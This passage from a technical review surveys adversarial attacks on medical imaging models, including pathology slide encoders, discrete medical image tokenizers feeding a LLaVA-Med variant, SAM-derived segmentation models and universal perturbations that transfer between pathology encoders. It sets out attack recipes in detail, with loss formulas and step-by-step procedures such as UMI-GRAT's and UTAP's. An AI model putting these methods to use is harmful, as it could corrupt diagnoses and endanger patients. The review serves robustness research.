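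Tumour detection is the only task on which all three models did badly, probably because a slide counts as positive if any part of it contains a tumour. A good detector therefore has to react to a single suspicious patch, and an attacker can exploit this by making one healthy patch look suspicious. The attack seems mostly to produce false alarms on this task. Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on healthy slides than on slides with tumours. The accuracies are also consistent with false alarms, since about 40% of the slides in this dataset contain tumours and a model that called every slide positive would be right about 40% of the time, close to TITAN's 41.8%. The attack can also hide a tumour, and sometimes did so when the altered patch was healthy tissue, which is harder to explain.

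Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to small changes. CHIEF has about 29 million parameters, TITAN 465 million and PRISM 1.2 billion, and their typical losses follow the same order. But three models are too few to establish this, especially as they were also trained differently. TITAN also lost more than PRISM on tumour detection under all four attacks.

FGSM, the crudest method, did the most damage to PRISM on every task. This is odd because repeated small steps usually make a white-box attack stronger. One possible reason is that the attacks maximise the change in the embedding, not the number of wrong diagnoses. Adding faint random noise to every patch undid most of the damage.

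### More patches or larger changes

An attacker can alter more patches or change each one more strongly. Liu and colleagues compared these options using MIM on two of the tasks. For kidney subtyping, raising the pixel budget on one patch from 4/255 to 64/255, which is easily visible, reduced TITAN's accuracy from 81.7% to 76.4%. Altering eight patches instead of one reduced its accuracy from 79.7% to 26.8%. For CHIEF, the larger pixel budget made almost no difference, while the extra patches reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 71.5%.

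Beyond some point, strengthening the noise in a single patch probably barely moves the slide's embedding any further, whereas each new patch does move it further. Eight patches are still less than 1% of a typical slide. The difference between adding patches and strengthening the noise was smaller for tumour detection, where one patch had already done most of the possible damage. Optimising the patches together or one after another made little difference, so limited computing power is not much of an obstacle for the attacker. The single-patch MIM attack on the kidney task took about half an hour on one graphics card for CHIEF, and just over nine hours on a more powerful card for TITAN.

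### Whether the same slide fails several tasks

These figures don't measure whether one altered slide makes several heads fail at once. Liu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a slide on which several predictions go wrong, but they don't count how often this happens. They sampled slides separately for each task, and four of the six tasks come from datasets they used for no other task.

The two brain tumour tasks come closest to a test, because they draw on the same collection of slides. After the FGSM attack, PRISM got 71.8% of subtypes and 48.5% of IDH predictions wrong, including errors it also makes without the attack. If both rates held for one set of slides, PRISM would get both predictions wrong on at least 20% of them, because the rates add up to about 120%. For TITAN, with error rates of 33.4% and 15.6%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 15.6%. These limits are rough,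 because the collection has fewer than half as many slides with an IDH label as with a subtype label.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is clearer. Pulfer and colleagues also tested classification and segmentation on a mid-sized DINOv2 encoder, using the same images for both heads. The embedding attack cut classification accuracy from 97.0% to 0.0% and the segmentation score from 80.8 to 7.5, so practically every image with a ruined segmentation must also have been misclassified. But their attack could change the whole image, which gave it far more influence over the embedding than an attack on one patch of a slide.

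### Image tokenizers

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested a different kind of shared encoder and came closer to counting joint failures. An image tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, so that a language model can process it much as it processes words. The tokenizer's encoder first computes a vector $h_i$ for each position in the image. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry $e_k$ in a codebook, a list of vectors fixed during training:

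$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|.$$

The index $q_i$ is the token, and a decoder can turn the chosen entries back into an image. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced MedITok, a tokenizer trained on over 33 million medical images, in *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*. It divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and describes each position with eight tokens, each from its own codebook of 4,096 entries, for a total of 2,048 tokens per image.

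Ma and colleagues also built a version of LLaVA-Med in which MedITok replaces the usual image encoder. They trained a new connecting layer and adapted the language model with LoRA. Loughzali and colleagues attacked this version, so their results don't apply to the original LLaVA-Med. As in the pathology study, the attacker has the encoder's weights. The attacker doesn't know the question and has no access to the language model.

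A codebook blocks some of these perturbations, because a vector keeps its token as long as it stays closest to the same entry. But a vector that is nearly as close to another entry needs only a small push to get a different token, as Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They attacked general-purpose tokenizers by maximising the total distance that the vectors $h_i$ move, and harmed image classifiers nearly as much as attacks that used the correct labels. They could also make a language model write a chosen caption by giving an image the tokens of another image that fitted the caption.

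### Why almost every token can change without harm

Loughzali and colleagues compared two attacks on MedITok and also tried random noise of the same maximum size. Both attacks push each vector towards the nearest cell boundary. Once a vector's token has changed, the "saturated" attack gains nothing from pushing the vector further, while the "unbounded" attack keeps pushing.

| Budget | Attack | Tokens changed | Distance moved | Answers still correct |
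|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Unbounded | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| 2/255 | Saturated | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| 4/255 | Unbounded | 99.8% | 65.1 | 13% |
| 4/255 | Saturated | 99.9% | 32.2 | 97% |
| 8/255 | Unbounded | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |
| 8/255 | Saturated | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
| 8/255 | Random noise | 74.6% | not given | 98% |

The distance that each attack moves the vectors explains these results much better than the number of changed tokens, which clearly can't account for them. Suppose the codebook entries lie along a line at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a clean vector at 0.4 gets the entry 0. The saturated attack moves the vector to 0.6 and stops, so it gets the entry 1, while the unbounded attack continues to 3.2, so it gets the entry 3. Both attacks change the token, but the language model receives the entry's value, not just its index, and that value is off by 1 after the saturated attack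 and by 3 after the unbounded one. Neighbouring entries presumably stand for similar image content, so replacing every token with a close neighbour leaves a description that the language model can still use.

As with other encoders, the harm an attack does to a head depends on the direction in which it moves the vectors as well as the distance. On VQ-16, a general-purpose tokenizer with a single codebook, the unbounded attack also moved the vectors about twice as far as the saturated one, but it did little harm to a linear head that classified the images from their codebook entries.

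The budgets in the table may be smaller than they look. Loughzali and colleagues say they apply them to inputs scaled from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so 8/255 would mean a change of four levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Some of their appendix tables give a different description, so the exact size is uncertain.

### What the wrong answers were about

The percentages come from only 99 answers about 60 images, so the 1% is a single answer. The questions were also easy, such as what type of scan the image is or which part of the body it shows. Under the unbounded attack at 8/255, the model mistook a chest X-ray and a retinal photograph for images of the abdomen.

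These easy questions do show joint failure, because the same altered image was used for every question about it. At 8/255, the model got both the type of scan and the body part wrong for 39 of 40 images, including all 20 retinal photographs and 19 of the 20 chest X-rays. For the remaining X-ray, it got only the type of scan wrong. However, a single language model gave both answers, and a model that can no longer recognize the image will fail on nearly any question. Separate heads, trained by different developers for different diagnoses, might not fail together as reliably.

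The results on diagnosis rest on even fewer cases. Without an attack, the model correctly judged whether 17 retinal photographs showed diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, and whether 16 skin lesions were benign or malignant. At 8/255, the unbounded attack led it to report disease in all seven healthy retinas and to miss disease in three of the ten affected ones. It called all six malignant lesions benign, but only two of the ten benign lesions malignant. The attacker can't choose which way the model errs. The model may have been giving its most common answer for each type of image once it could no longer use the picture. It already did this with pneumonia, answering "no" for all 20 chest X-rays before any attack, so Loughzali and colleagues excluded that question from their main results.

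### One tokenizer, two uses

A larger experiment, with 256 images from each of three datasets, shows that a perturbation can ruin one use of a shared encoder but not another. Loughzali and colleagues used MedITok's output for diagnosis in two ways. They applied a linear head directly to the codebook entries, and they also had the decoder turn the entries back into an image for a separate classifier to diagnose. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

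At 2/255, the unbounded attack reduced the linear head's AUC from 0.919 to 0.239, but the second classifier's only from 0.954 to 0.923. Scrambling the embedding would leave an AUC near 0.5, so 0.239 means that the head now tended to rank healthy images above diseased ones. At 8/255, the linear head's AUC fell to 0.104 and the second classifier's to 0.697. An attacker who knew the correct label and had the second classifier's weights produced the opposite pattern. At 2/255, this attack reduced that classifier's AUC to zero and left the linear head's at 0.744.

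Medical pretraining gave no protection. Of four tokenizers tested with a linear head, MedITok was the most accurate on clean images but lost the most under the unbounded attack. UniTok, a general-purpose tokenizer with the same architecture, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721. Ma and colleagues started MedITok's training from UniTok's weights, so a perturbation computed on UniTok might also work on MedITok, but Loughzali and colleagues attacked each tokenizer only with perturbations computed on its own weights.

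## From the public Segment Anything Model to medical segmentation models

When a developer fine-tunes the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on medical scans, an attacker can download the original weights but doesn't have the fine-tuned ones. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the original weights are enough to attack the fine-tuned model. One of the models they attacked segments organs on abdominal CT, and most of what is known about this kind of attack on medical models comes from that test.

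This case matters because SAM often needs adapting before it is useful on scans. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that SAM 3, a recent version, did well on some medical datasets and failed almost completely on others.

### An attack that works for any click or box

Besides its image encoder $E$ and mask decoder $D$, SAM has a small prompt encoder $P$, which turns the user's click or box $p$ into numbers. The decoder combines these with the image's embedding:

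$$y = D\big(E(x),\ P(p)\big).$$

The output $y$ has one score per pixel, and the pixels that score above zero form the mask. SAM's image encoder comes in three sizes, called ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H from smallest to largest.

An attacker who runs PGD through the decoder has to pick a prompt, and the clinician will probably pick a different one. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) measured how much this matters on ordinary photographs, with perturbations limited to 8/255. It tried to make SAM's mask disappear and scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area the clean and attacked masks share divided by the total area they cover. An attack computed for a single click prompt cut the IoU to 0.05 for that click, but only to 0.42 for clicks elsewhere. Optimising for 100 clicks at once cut it to 0.12 for new clicks, and optimising for 400 cut it to 0.10.

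Because the embedding $E(x)$ is the same for every prompt, the attacker can use a simpler method that leaves out the decoder and attacks the encoder alone. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, compared the two approaches in a targeted attack that tried to make SAM draw the mask it would draw on a different image. The attack through the decoder, optimised for 100 clicks, matched the target masks with an IoU of 58% on those clicks and 47% on new ones. The encoder attack, which pulled the image's embedding towards the target image's, reached 76%. Zheng and colleagues think the decoder attack does worse because the clicks compete with each other during optimisation.

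These perturbations were made on the smallest SAM and worked much worse on the other two, with an IoU of 26% on ViT-L and 23% on ViT-H. Adding a term to the loss raised these figures to 31% and 27%, and also smoothing the gradients raised them to 34% and 30%. The three sizes learned from the same images but don't share weights, so even within one model family, an attack works much better when it uses the target model's own encoder.

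### How fine-tuning turns the attack off course

Attacking the encoder also suits models fine-tuned from SAM, because developers who adapt SAM usually retrain its small decoder completely but want to keep most of what the image encoder has learned. Xia and colleagues assume an attacker who has the public SAM and the image to be altered, but has no access to the fine-tuned model's weights or training data and doesn't know its task. The obvious plan is to run an embedding attack on the public encoder and hope it also works on the fine-tuned one.

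Fine-tuning interferes with this plan by changing the gradients. To show how, Xia and colleagues split the encoder into $m$ modules that run one after another. Module $i$ of the public encoder computes a function $f^i$. In the victim, the same module computes $f^i + h^i$, where $h^i$ is whatever fine-tuning has changed. The chain rule gives the gradient of a whole network as a product of the gradients of its modules. If $\Delta\delta_\tau$ is the step that would be best against the victim and $\Delta\delta_s$ is the step that the public encoder suggests, the difference between them is

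$$\Delta\delta_\tau - \Delta\delta_s = \nabla\mathcal L(y^m)\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f^i + \nabla h^i\big) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f^i\Big),$$

where $y^m$ is the final embedding. This is their Proposition 1. In words, the attacker's direction is off by everything in the victim's gradient that involves at least one fine-tuned change. With only two modules, the large bracket comes to

$$\nabla h^2\,\nabla f^1 + \nabla f^2\,\nabla h^1 + \nabla h^2\,\nabla h^1.$$

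More modules add more of these terms, so small changes can add up. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the gradient by 5 degrees at each of the 12 layers of a ViT-B encoder. If all the rotations go the same way, the attacker's direction is off by 60 degrees, and each step has about half the effect on the victim that the best step of the same length would have. If the rotations go in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of only about 17 degrees.

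The proposition gives a formula for the error but doesn't estimate its size, so we can't use it to decide which of these is closer to the truth. It also leaves out one source of error, because both products use the values that flow through the victim's layers, while the attacker can compute gradients only at the values that flow through the public encoder. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the drift matters in practice.

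### A starting pattern and a noisier loss

Xia and colleagues' attack, UMI-GRAT, adds two things to MI-FGSM, the momentum attack used in the pathology experiments under the name MIM.

The first addition is a universal starting pattern, which the attacker computes once, in advance, from 20,000 ordinary photographs. It is meant to capture a weakness of SAM that survives fine-tuning. The attacker keeps two copies of the pattern and updates them in different ways:

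1. The first copy takes five ordinary attack steps on an image, to make the pattern a good place to start an attack from.
2. The second copy makes the smallest change that pushes the image's embedding past a set distance, to make the pattern work on as many images as possible without further steps.
3. The average of the two copies becomes the new pattern, and the process repeats for seven rounds.

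For example, if a pixel of the pattern ends a round at +8 in the first copy and +5 in the second, it starts the next round at +6.5.

When the attacker has a scan to alter, they first adjust the pattern with one step meant to make the scan's average embedding more like an ordinary photograph's. They then take ten steps of size 2/255, within a budget of 10/255.

The second addition changes the loss that these ten steps increase. If $d^i$ is the difference between the attacked and clean outputs of module $i$, a plain embedding attack maximises the size of $d^m$ alone. UMI-GRAT maximises

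$$\mathcal L_{GR} = \Big\|\, d^m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\, d^i \,\Big\|,$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are random noise. The noise stands in for the unknown changes $h^i$. A perturbation that works only for the exact gradients of the public encoder does poorly when noise disturbs them, so the attacker should end up with one that tolerates some drift.

The derivation of this loss is fairly loose. Xia and colleagues multiply each module's gradient by noise and drop the smaller terms, but the terms they keep should also include the later modules' gradients, which are missing. The loss may also work for a simpler reason. If the noise averages zero, larger differences $d^i$ in the middle of the network make the loss larger on average, whatever their direction. The attacker is therefore also pushing the encoder's intermediate layers away from their clean values, much as Hu and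 colleagues did deliberately when they attacked every layer of CLIP.

### The test on abdominal CT

Xia and colleagues call their medical victim model "Medical SAM", which could easily be mistaken for MedSAM. They cite Zhang and Liu for it, whose model is called SAMed according to *Robust SAM* (2025), a study of attacks and defences for SAM. MedSAM's developers fine-tuned SAM on a very large medical dataset, while Zhang and Liu adapted a ViT-B SAM with LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen. SAMed's encoder is therefore probably much closer to the public SAM's than MedSAM's is.

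The scores are Dice scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A Dice score is twice the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each that share 800 pixels score 80. The test images came from a public collection of 3,779 abdominal CT images with 13 organs marked.

The table gives the results for SAMed and two other models derived from SAM, one that finds shadows in photographs and one that finds camouflaged objects such as animals. A lower number means a stronger attack, except for the shadow model, where a higher number does.

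| Attack | Organs on CT (Dice) | Shadows (error rate, %) | Camouflaged objects (similarity to true mask, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 88.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 37.2 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 25.7 | 5.20 | 41.4 |
| MI-FGSM with starting pattern only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 36.1 |
| MI-FGSM with noisy loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 36.9 |
| UMI-GRAT (both) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 36.0 |

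Even the plain momentum attack, which used no medical training data and only ten steps, halved SAMed's Dice score. The best earlier method, block shuffle and rotation, lowered it to 25.7. UMI-GRAT lowered it to 5.22, meaning the predicted organs hardly overlapped the real ones.

Nearly all of the improvement over the plain attack comes from the noisy loss. The noisy loss alone lowers the score by 34.5 points and the starting pattern alone by 3.3, while the two together lower it by 35.6. The noisy loss also strengthened a different basic attack, PGN, reducing SAMed's Dice score under that attack from 43.2 to 15.5.

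These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. In five repeat runs on a subset of the images, UMI-GRAT left an average Dice score of 2.0 (standard deviation 0.3), while MI-FGSM left 31.4 (standard deviation 1.1). UMI-GRAT takes only 0.36 seconds per image on one graphics card, not counting the time to prepare the starting pattern.

Xia and colleagues also looked at the embeddings directly, and the results fit their account of drift. On CT images, MI-FGSM moved the public encoder's embeddings a long way but SAMed's much less. With UMI-GRAT, the two sets of embeddings moved by more similar amounts.

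It isn't entirely clear which size of SAM the attacker had in the CT test. Xia and colleagues computed the starting pattern on ViT-H, the largest size, but for the attack they specify only "the open-sourced SAM". It was probably ViT-B, the size SAMed is built on, because they timed their attacks on ViT-B using the same model of graphics card as in the medical experiment. If it was ViT-H, the result would be more alarming, because the attacker wouldn't have needed the same size of SAM as the target.

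A separate test on 500 ordinary photographs measured how well attacks made on each public size of SAM worked against the others. With ViT-B as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT did much better than MI-FGSM on both larger sizes, reducing IoU on ViT-H to 15%, compared with 35% for MI-FGSM. With ViT-L as the surrogate, however, UMI-GRAT did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on both of the other sizes.

### Why camouflaged animals were an easier target

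The results on camouflage images were quite different from those on CT. MI-FGSM alone lowered the score from 88.3 to 37.2, and UMI-GRAT barely improved on that. On another set of camouflage images, the earlier method ILPD was slightly stronger than UMI-GRAT.

Xia and colleagues attribute this to how closely each task resembles SAM's original training. Photographs of camouflaged animals look like SAM's training images, and finding the animal is much like SAM's original task, so the fine-tuned encoder still responds to a perturbation much as the public one does. CT images and shadows are less like what SAM learned, so fine-tuning presumably changes more of the features that matter for them, and an attack needs more help to transfer.

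I find this plausible for the noisy loss, which helped a lot with CT and shadows and hardly at all with camouflage.

The starting pattern is harder to judge because Xia and colleagues computed it on ViT-H. The shadow and camouflage models both descend from ViT-H, but SAMed descends from ViT-B. The pattern may have had little effect on CT simply because it was computed on a different encoder from SAMed's.

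A later attack called VeSCA suggests that gradient drift is only part of the problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, also used only SAM's encoder and a budget of 10/255. Where other attacks look for one altered image, VeSCA looks for groups of four such that any weighted average of a group still works as an attack, and then picks one of these averages at random. Its starting point comes from maximising

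$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_1 - \|E(x+\delta)-\mu_S\|_1,$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average embedding of just 40 of SAM's own training images. The first term pushes the image's embedding away from its clean position, and the second pulls it towards the kind of image that SAM knows.

On the shadow task, adding the second term raised the victim's error rate from 6.0% to 11.5%. In the same tests, UMI-GRAT reached 12.0% and the full VeSCA reached 13.2%. VeSCA has no noisy loss, so making an unfamiliar image look more familiar to SAM seems to help about as much as allowing for drift. An attacker might do better on CT by combining the two, but Qin and colleagues did not test any medical models.

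One of their victim models, SAM-Road, maps roads in satellite images but is still relevant to medicine. It appears to be the only one whose developers fine-tuned the whole encoder, as MedSAM's did. Without an attack, it found 67.9% of the roads. The plain momentum attack reduced this to 34.1%, UMI-GRAT to 23.0% and VeSCA to 20.0%. Full fine-tuning didn't protect SAM-Road, but MedSAM's encoder might have changed more because its medical training set was much larger.

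### Medical segmentation models that share no weights

Xia and colleagues didn't attack any medical model unrelated to SAM, so their results don't show how much of SAMed's weakness comes from sharing weights with the surrogate. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) provide a rough comparison in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six 3D segmentation networks from scratch on each of four sets of scans, and used each network in turn as the surrogate against the other five. One of the sets, BTCV, comes from the same public challenge as the CT images in the SAMed test.

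The table shows how many Dice points the victims lost. The pixel attacks (FGSM and PGD) had a budget of 8/255. Each range runs from the least to the most effective surrogate, with each surrogate's result averaged over its five victims.

| Scans | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred | FGSM, transferred | Frequency attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 41.3 | 1.3–4.4 | 3.4–6.5 | 31.6–47.7 |
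| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 47.9 | 2.9–6.1 | 6.4–9.1 | 41.9–50.2 |
| Heart MRI (ACDC) | 61.5 | 1.6–6.1 | 3.7–7.8 | 22.9–27.8 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 38.9 | 4.8–15.9 | 11.6–16.1 | 6.4–9.9 |

On BTCV, PGD lowered the unrelated victims' scores by at most 4.4 points on average, even though surrogate and victim had learned the same task from the same scans. The plain momentum attack lowered SAMed's score by 41 points, although the attacker did not know the task. We would expect this difference if shared weights matter more than shared data. But Malik's study also differs in that its victims work on 3D blocks of a scan, its budget was slightly smaller, and its attack maximised segmentation error instead of the change in an embedding.

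The last column shows that independent models are vulnerable too. The frequency attack, VAFA, divides the scan into blocks and alters the frequency components of each one. It transferred far better than the pixel attacks on three of the four sets. The comparison isn't under equal constraints, because VAFA doesn't have to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, but its scans were usually closer to the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Malik and colleagues traced the damage to low frequencies, meaning broad, smooth changes in brightness. Perhaps different networks depend on the same broad patterns even when they react differently to fine detail.

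Malik and colleagues also tested their altered scans on SAM-Med3D, a 3D foundation model for medical segmentation. The pixel attacks didn't transfer to it. The frequency attack did, but it did less harm than it had to the networks trained on a single dataset. They attribute this robustness to SAM-Med3D's large and varied training data. That may be right, but none of the surrogates was related to SAM-Med3D, so the test doesn't show how well it would resist attacks made with a closely related model.

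### Medical versions of SAM 2 and SAM 3

There appear to be no published transfer attacks on MedSAM, on SAM-Med2D (another medical version of SAM), or on the medical versions of SAM 2 and SAM 3. *When Background Matters* (2026) uses a medical SAM, but only to help the attacker locate organs and lesions. The medical evidence on transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned descendants therefore comes from one victim model, SAMed, tested on one set of CT images.

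This is a considerable gap because developers are already adapting the newer models. SAM 3 can take a short phrase as a prompt and mark everything that matches it. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) shows how the prompt "lesion" can mark all the lesions in an image at once, whereas a click or box would mark only one.

Attacks on the general-purpose SAM 2 and SAM 3 at least show whether one perturbation can work for many prompts. SAM 2 segments video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model follows it through the rest using a memory of earlier frames. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that methods designed for SAM work poorly on SAM 2. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, DarkSAM cut SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They attribute this to the prompt and the memory,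 which keep guiding the model when a single frame goes wrong. Some medical versions of SAM 2 treat the slices of a scan as frames of a video, so the prompt and memory might protect them too.

The UAP-SAM2 attack adds one noise pattern to every frame and also tries to make each frame's embedding unlike the previous frame's, which corrupts the model's memory. On videos, the smallest SAM 2 normally has an IoU of roughly 76%. Patterns optimised with clicks reduced this to 38% on average. Patterns optimised with boxes and tested with clicks reduced it to 48%, so they kept most of their strength when the prompt type changed.

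In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a single pattern meant to fool SAM 3 whether it is prompted with clicks, boxes or phrases. SAM 3 first decides whether the requested object is in the image, and their attack, AdvPCS, pushes it towards deciding that the object is absent. While optimising the pattern, they repeatedly chose the prompts that were hardest to defeat, such as the rewording of a phrase that made SAM 3 most confident that the object was present.

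Phrases were the least robust prompts. On one set of videos, the pattern reduced SAM 3's IoU with phrases from 68% to zero. Boxes were the most robust. On another set, the IoU fell from 70% to 8% with clicks, but only from 88% to 41% with boxes, probably because a box still gives the model the object's location and size. If medical versions behave the same way, a clinician who draws a box around a tumour would get a more reliable mask under attack than one who types "tumour".

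Retraining a small part of SAM 3 may not protect it much from attack. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) made another universal pattern for SAM 3, which also worked unchanged on the updated SAM 3.1. Fine-tuning a lightweight head to counter the pattern restored only a little of the model's performance. If a hospital kept SAM 3's encoder and trained only a new head, its model would probably have the same weakness, though nobody has yet tried this on medical images.

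## One noise pattern against independently trained pathology encoders

Different teams trained UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath on slides from different hospitals. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used UNI2-h to compute one fixed noise pattern, which they call a universal and transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP). The pattern still cut the accuracy of a classifier built on Virchow2 from 97% to 26%.

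The work first appeared in October 2025 as a preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. The June 2026 journal version adds victim models and datasets and changes the explanation of why the pattern transfers.

### How the attacker makes the pattern

The attacker starts with 900 patches of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour. Each patch is 224 by 224 pixels and covers about a tenth of a millimetre of tissue. The encoder $E$ stays frozen, and the only thing that changes during the optimisation is the pattern $p$, which begins as zero everywhere. One step goes as follows:

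1. Divide the pattern into a 16-by-16 grid of tiles, each 14 by 14 pixels. Keep 130 of the 256 tiles at random and switch the others off.
2. Add what remains of the pattern to five clean patches.
3. Pass the clean and altered patches through the encoder and take the class token of each as its embedding.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each clean embedding and its altered version, and then the gradient of this similarity, leaving out the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights.
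5. Move the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the similarity, and clip every value to within 20/255 of zero.

If $M$ is the random mask, with 1 in the tiles the attacker keeps and 0 elsewhere, the attacker is in effect solving

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le 20/255}\ \frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=1}^{900} \mathbb E_M\Big[\cos\big(E(x_i + p\odot M),\ E(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the pattern by the mask pixel by pixel and $\mathbb E_M$ averages over random masks. This is close to the embedding attack by Pulfer and colleagues, except that it optimises one pattern for all images and doesn't subtract a mean embedding. Like the other embedding losses, this one has no useful gradient at the clean image, so rounding errors presumably get the pattern moving.

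Ten passes through the 900 patches make 1,800 steps, which took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using more patches, up to the full collection of 100,000, brought no significant improvement.

The step size is $\alpha = \epsilon\theta B/(255LN)$, where $\epsilon = 20$ is the budget in levels, $B = 5$ the batch size, $L = 10$ the number of passes and $N = 900$ the number of patches. If each step moves every pixel by the full $\alpha$, the steps add up to $\theta$ times the budget. With $\theta = 10$, a step is about 0.11 levels, and the 1,800 steps add up to 200 levels. A larger $\theta$ therefore drives more of the pattern to its limits of +20 and −20.

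Raising $\theta$ made the attack on UNI2-h, the surrogate, steadily stronger. Against the other encoders, the attack was strongest at $\theta = 10$ and weakened at higher values, so a pattern can overfit its surrogate. Wang and colleagues used $\theta = 10$ for their main results. If they chose it by looking at the victim encoders' accuracy, they used information that a real attacker would lack.

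### Why a weaker attack on the surrogate transfers better

The random mask and the incomplete gradient both come from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which developed them on ordinary photographs.

When the attacker changes a pixel, both the values $v$ that patches pass to each other and the attention weights $a$ on those values can change. For a single term of the weighted sum, the product rule gives

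$$d(av) = a\,dv + v\,da.$$

Attention dropping treats the attention weights as fixed, so it keeps $a\,dv$ and deletes $v\,da$. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, and that brightening a pixel raises $v$ by 0.1 and lowers $a$ by 0.04. The full change is $0.05 - 0.08 = -0.03$, so an attacker who wants to raise this term on the surrogate should darken the pixel. With attention dropping, the attacker counts only the 0.05 and brightens it instead. If brightening the pixel has the same effect on $v$ in the victim but raises $a$ by 0.01, the full change there is $0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07$, so brightening is the right choice for the victim.

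The method thus assumes that values respond to image changes more similarly across models than attention weights do. If so, the attacker loses some accuracy about the surrogate but little information that would have helped against other models.

Masking works against a different kind of overfitting. A pattern optimised as a whole can depend on many tiles acting together, and their combined effect may exist only in the surrogate. With 130 of 256 tiles switched on at each step, a given pair is on together in about a quarter of the steps, and a given five in only about 3%. The optimisation therefore favours tiles that do harm alone or in small groups.

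Wei and colleagues measured the effect using ViT-B/16, a photograph classifier, as the surrogate. They attacked 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They averaged the success rates over other transformers and over ordinary convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches.

| Attack | Success on other transformers | Success on convolutional networks |
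|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| With masking | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| With attention dropping | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| With both, plus a reward for larger perturbations | 59.2% | 36.2% |

Wang and colleagues found the trade-off this account predicts when they tested pathology encoders. Removing both techniques made the pattern more damaging to UNI2-h and less damaging to the other encoders. Removing masking alone gave the poorest transfer, so masking mattered most here, whereas attention dropping had helped more in the photograph experiments. This difference may arise because a pattern has more opportunity to overfit over 1,800 steps than over ten.

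Wang and colleagues also trained the pattern to maximise a classifier's error instead of the change in the embedding, and this version transferred noticeably worse to every other encoder.

### Results on encoders the attacker never used

The victims came from a pool of seven public encoders: UNI2-h, Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow (the predecessor of Virchow2) and three models from the company Bioptimus (H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini). For each encoder, Wang and colleagues trained a linear head on clean patches to recognise the nine tissue classes, and tested it on 7,180 patches from 50 other patients, with and without the pattern.

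With the pattern made on UNI2-h, accuracy changed as follows:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the surrogate) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random guessing among nine classes would be right about 11% of the time, so the classifier on UNI2-h had become useless. Virchow's accuracy fell to 24.5%, about as far as Virchow2's. Prov-GigaPath held up better but still misclassified half of the patches.

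Each of the seven encoders also served as the surrogate, giving a seven-by-seven matrix of seven white-box attacks and 42 transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues report that the patterns transferred in every pairing. However, not all 42 pairings are independent, because eight match two encoders from the same company, and Bioptimus made H0-mini by distilling H-optimus-0. The patterns made on UNI2-h are better evidence of transfer between independently trained encoders, because none of the other six encoders comes from the same laboratory.

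Prov-GigaPath's better result may be partly due to how it prepares images. According to *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the slide model of the same name, Prov-GigaPath's standard procedure enlarges an image to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, while those for UNI and Virchow2 resize directly to 224. Prov-GigaPath's procedure would stretch the noise on a 224-pixel patch by a seventh, smooth it slightly and discard almost a quarter of its area. Wang and colleagues used the preprocessing supplied with each encoder, but it isn't clear whether this included the resizing. Their noise pattern seems sensitive to this kind of change, since a blurring filter removed most of the standard version's effect.

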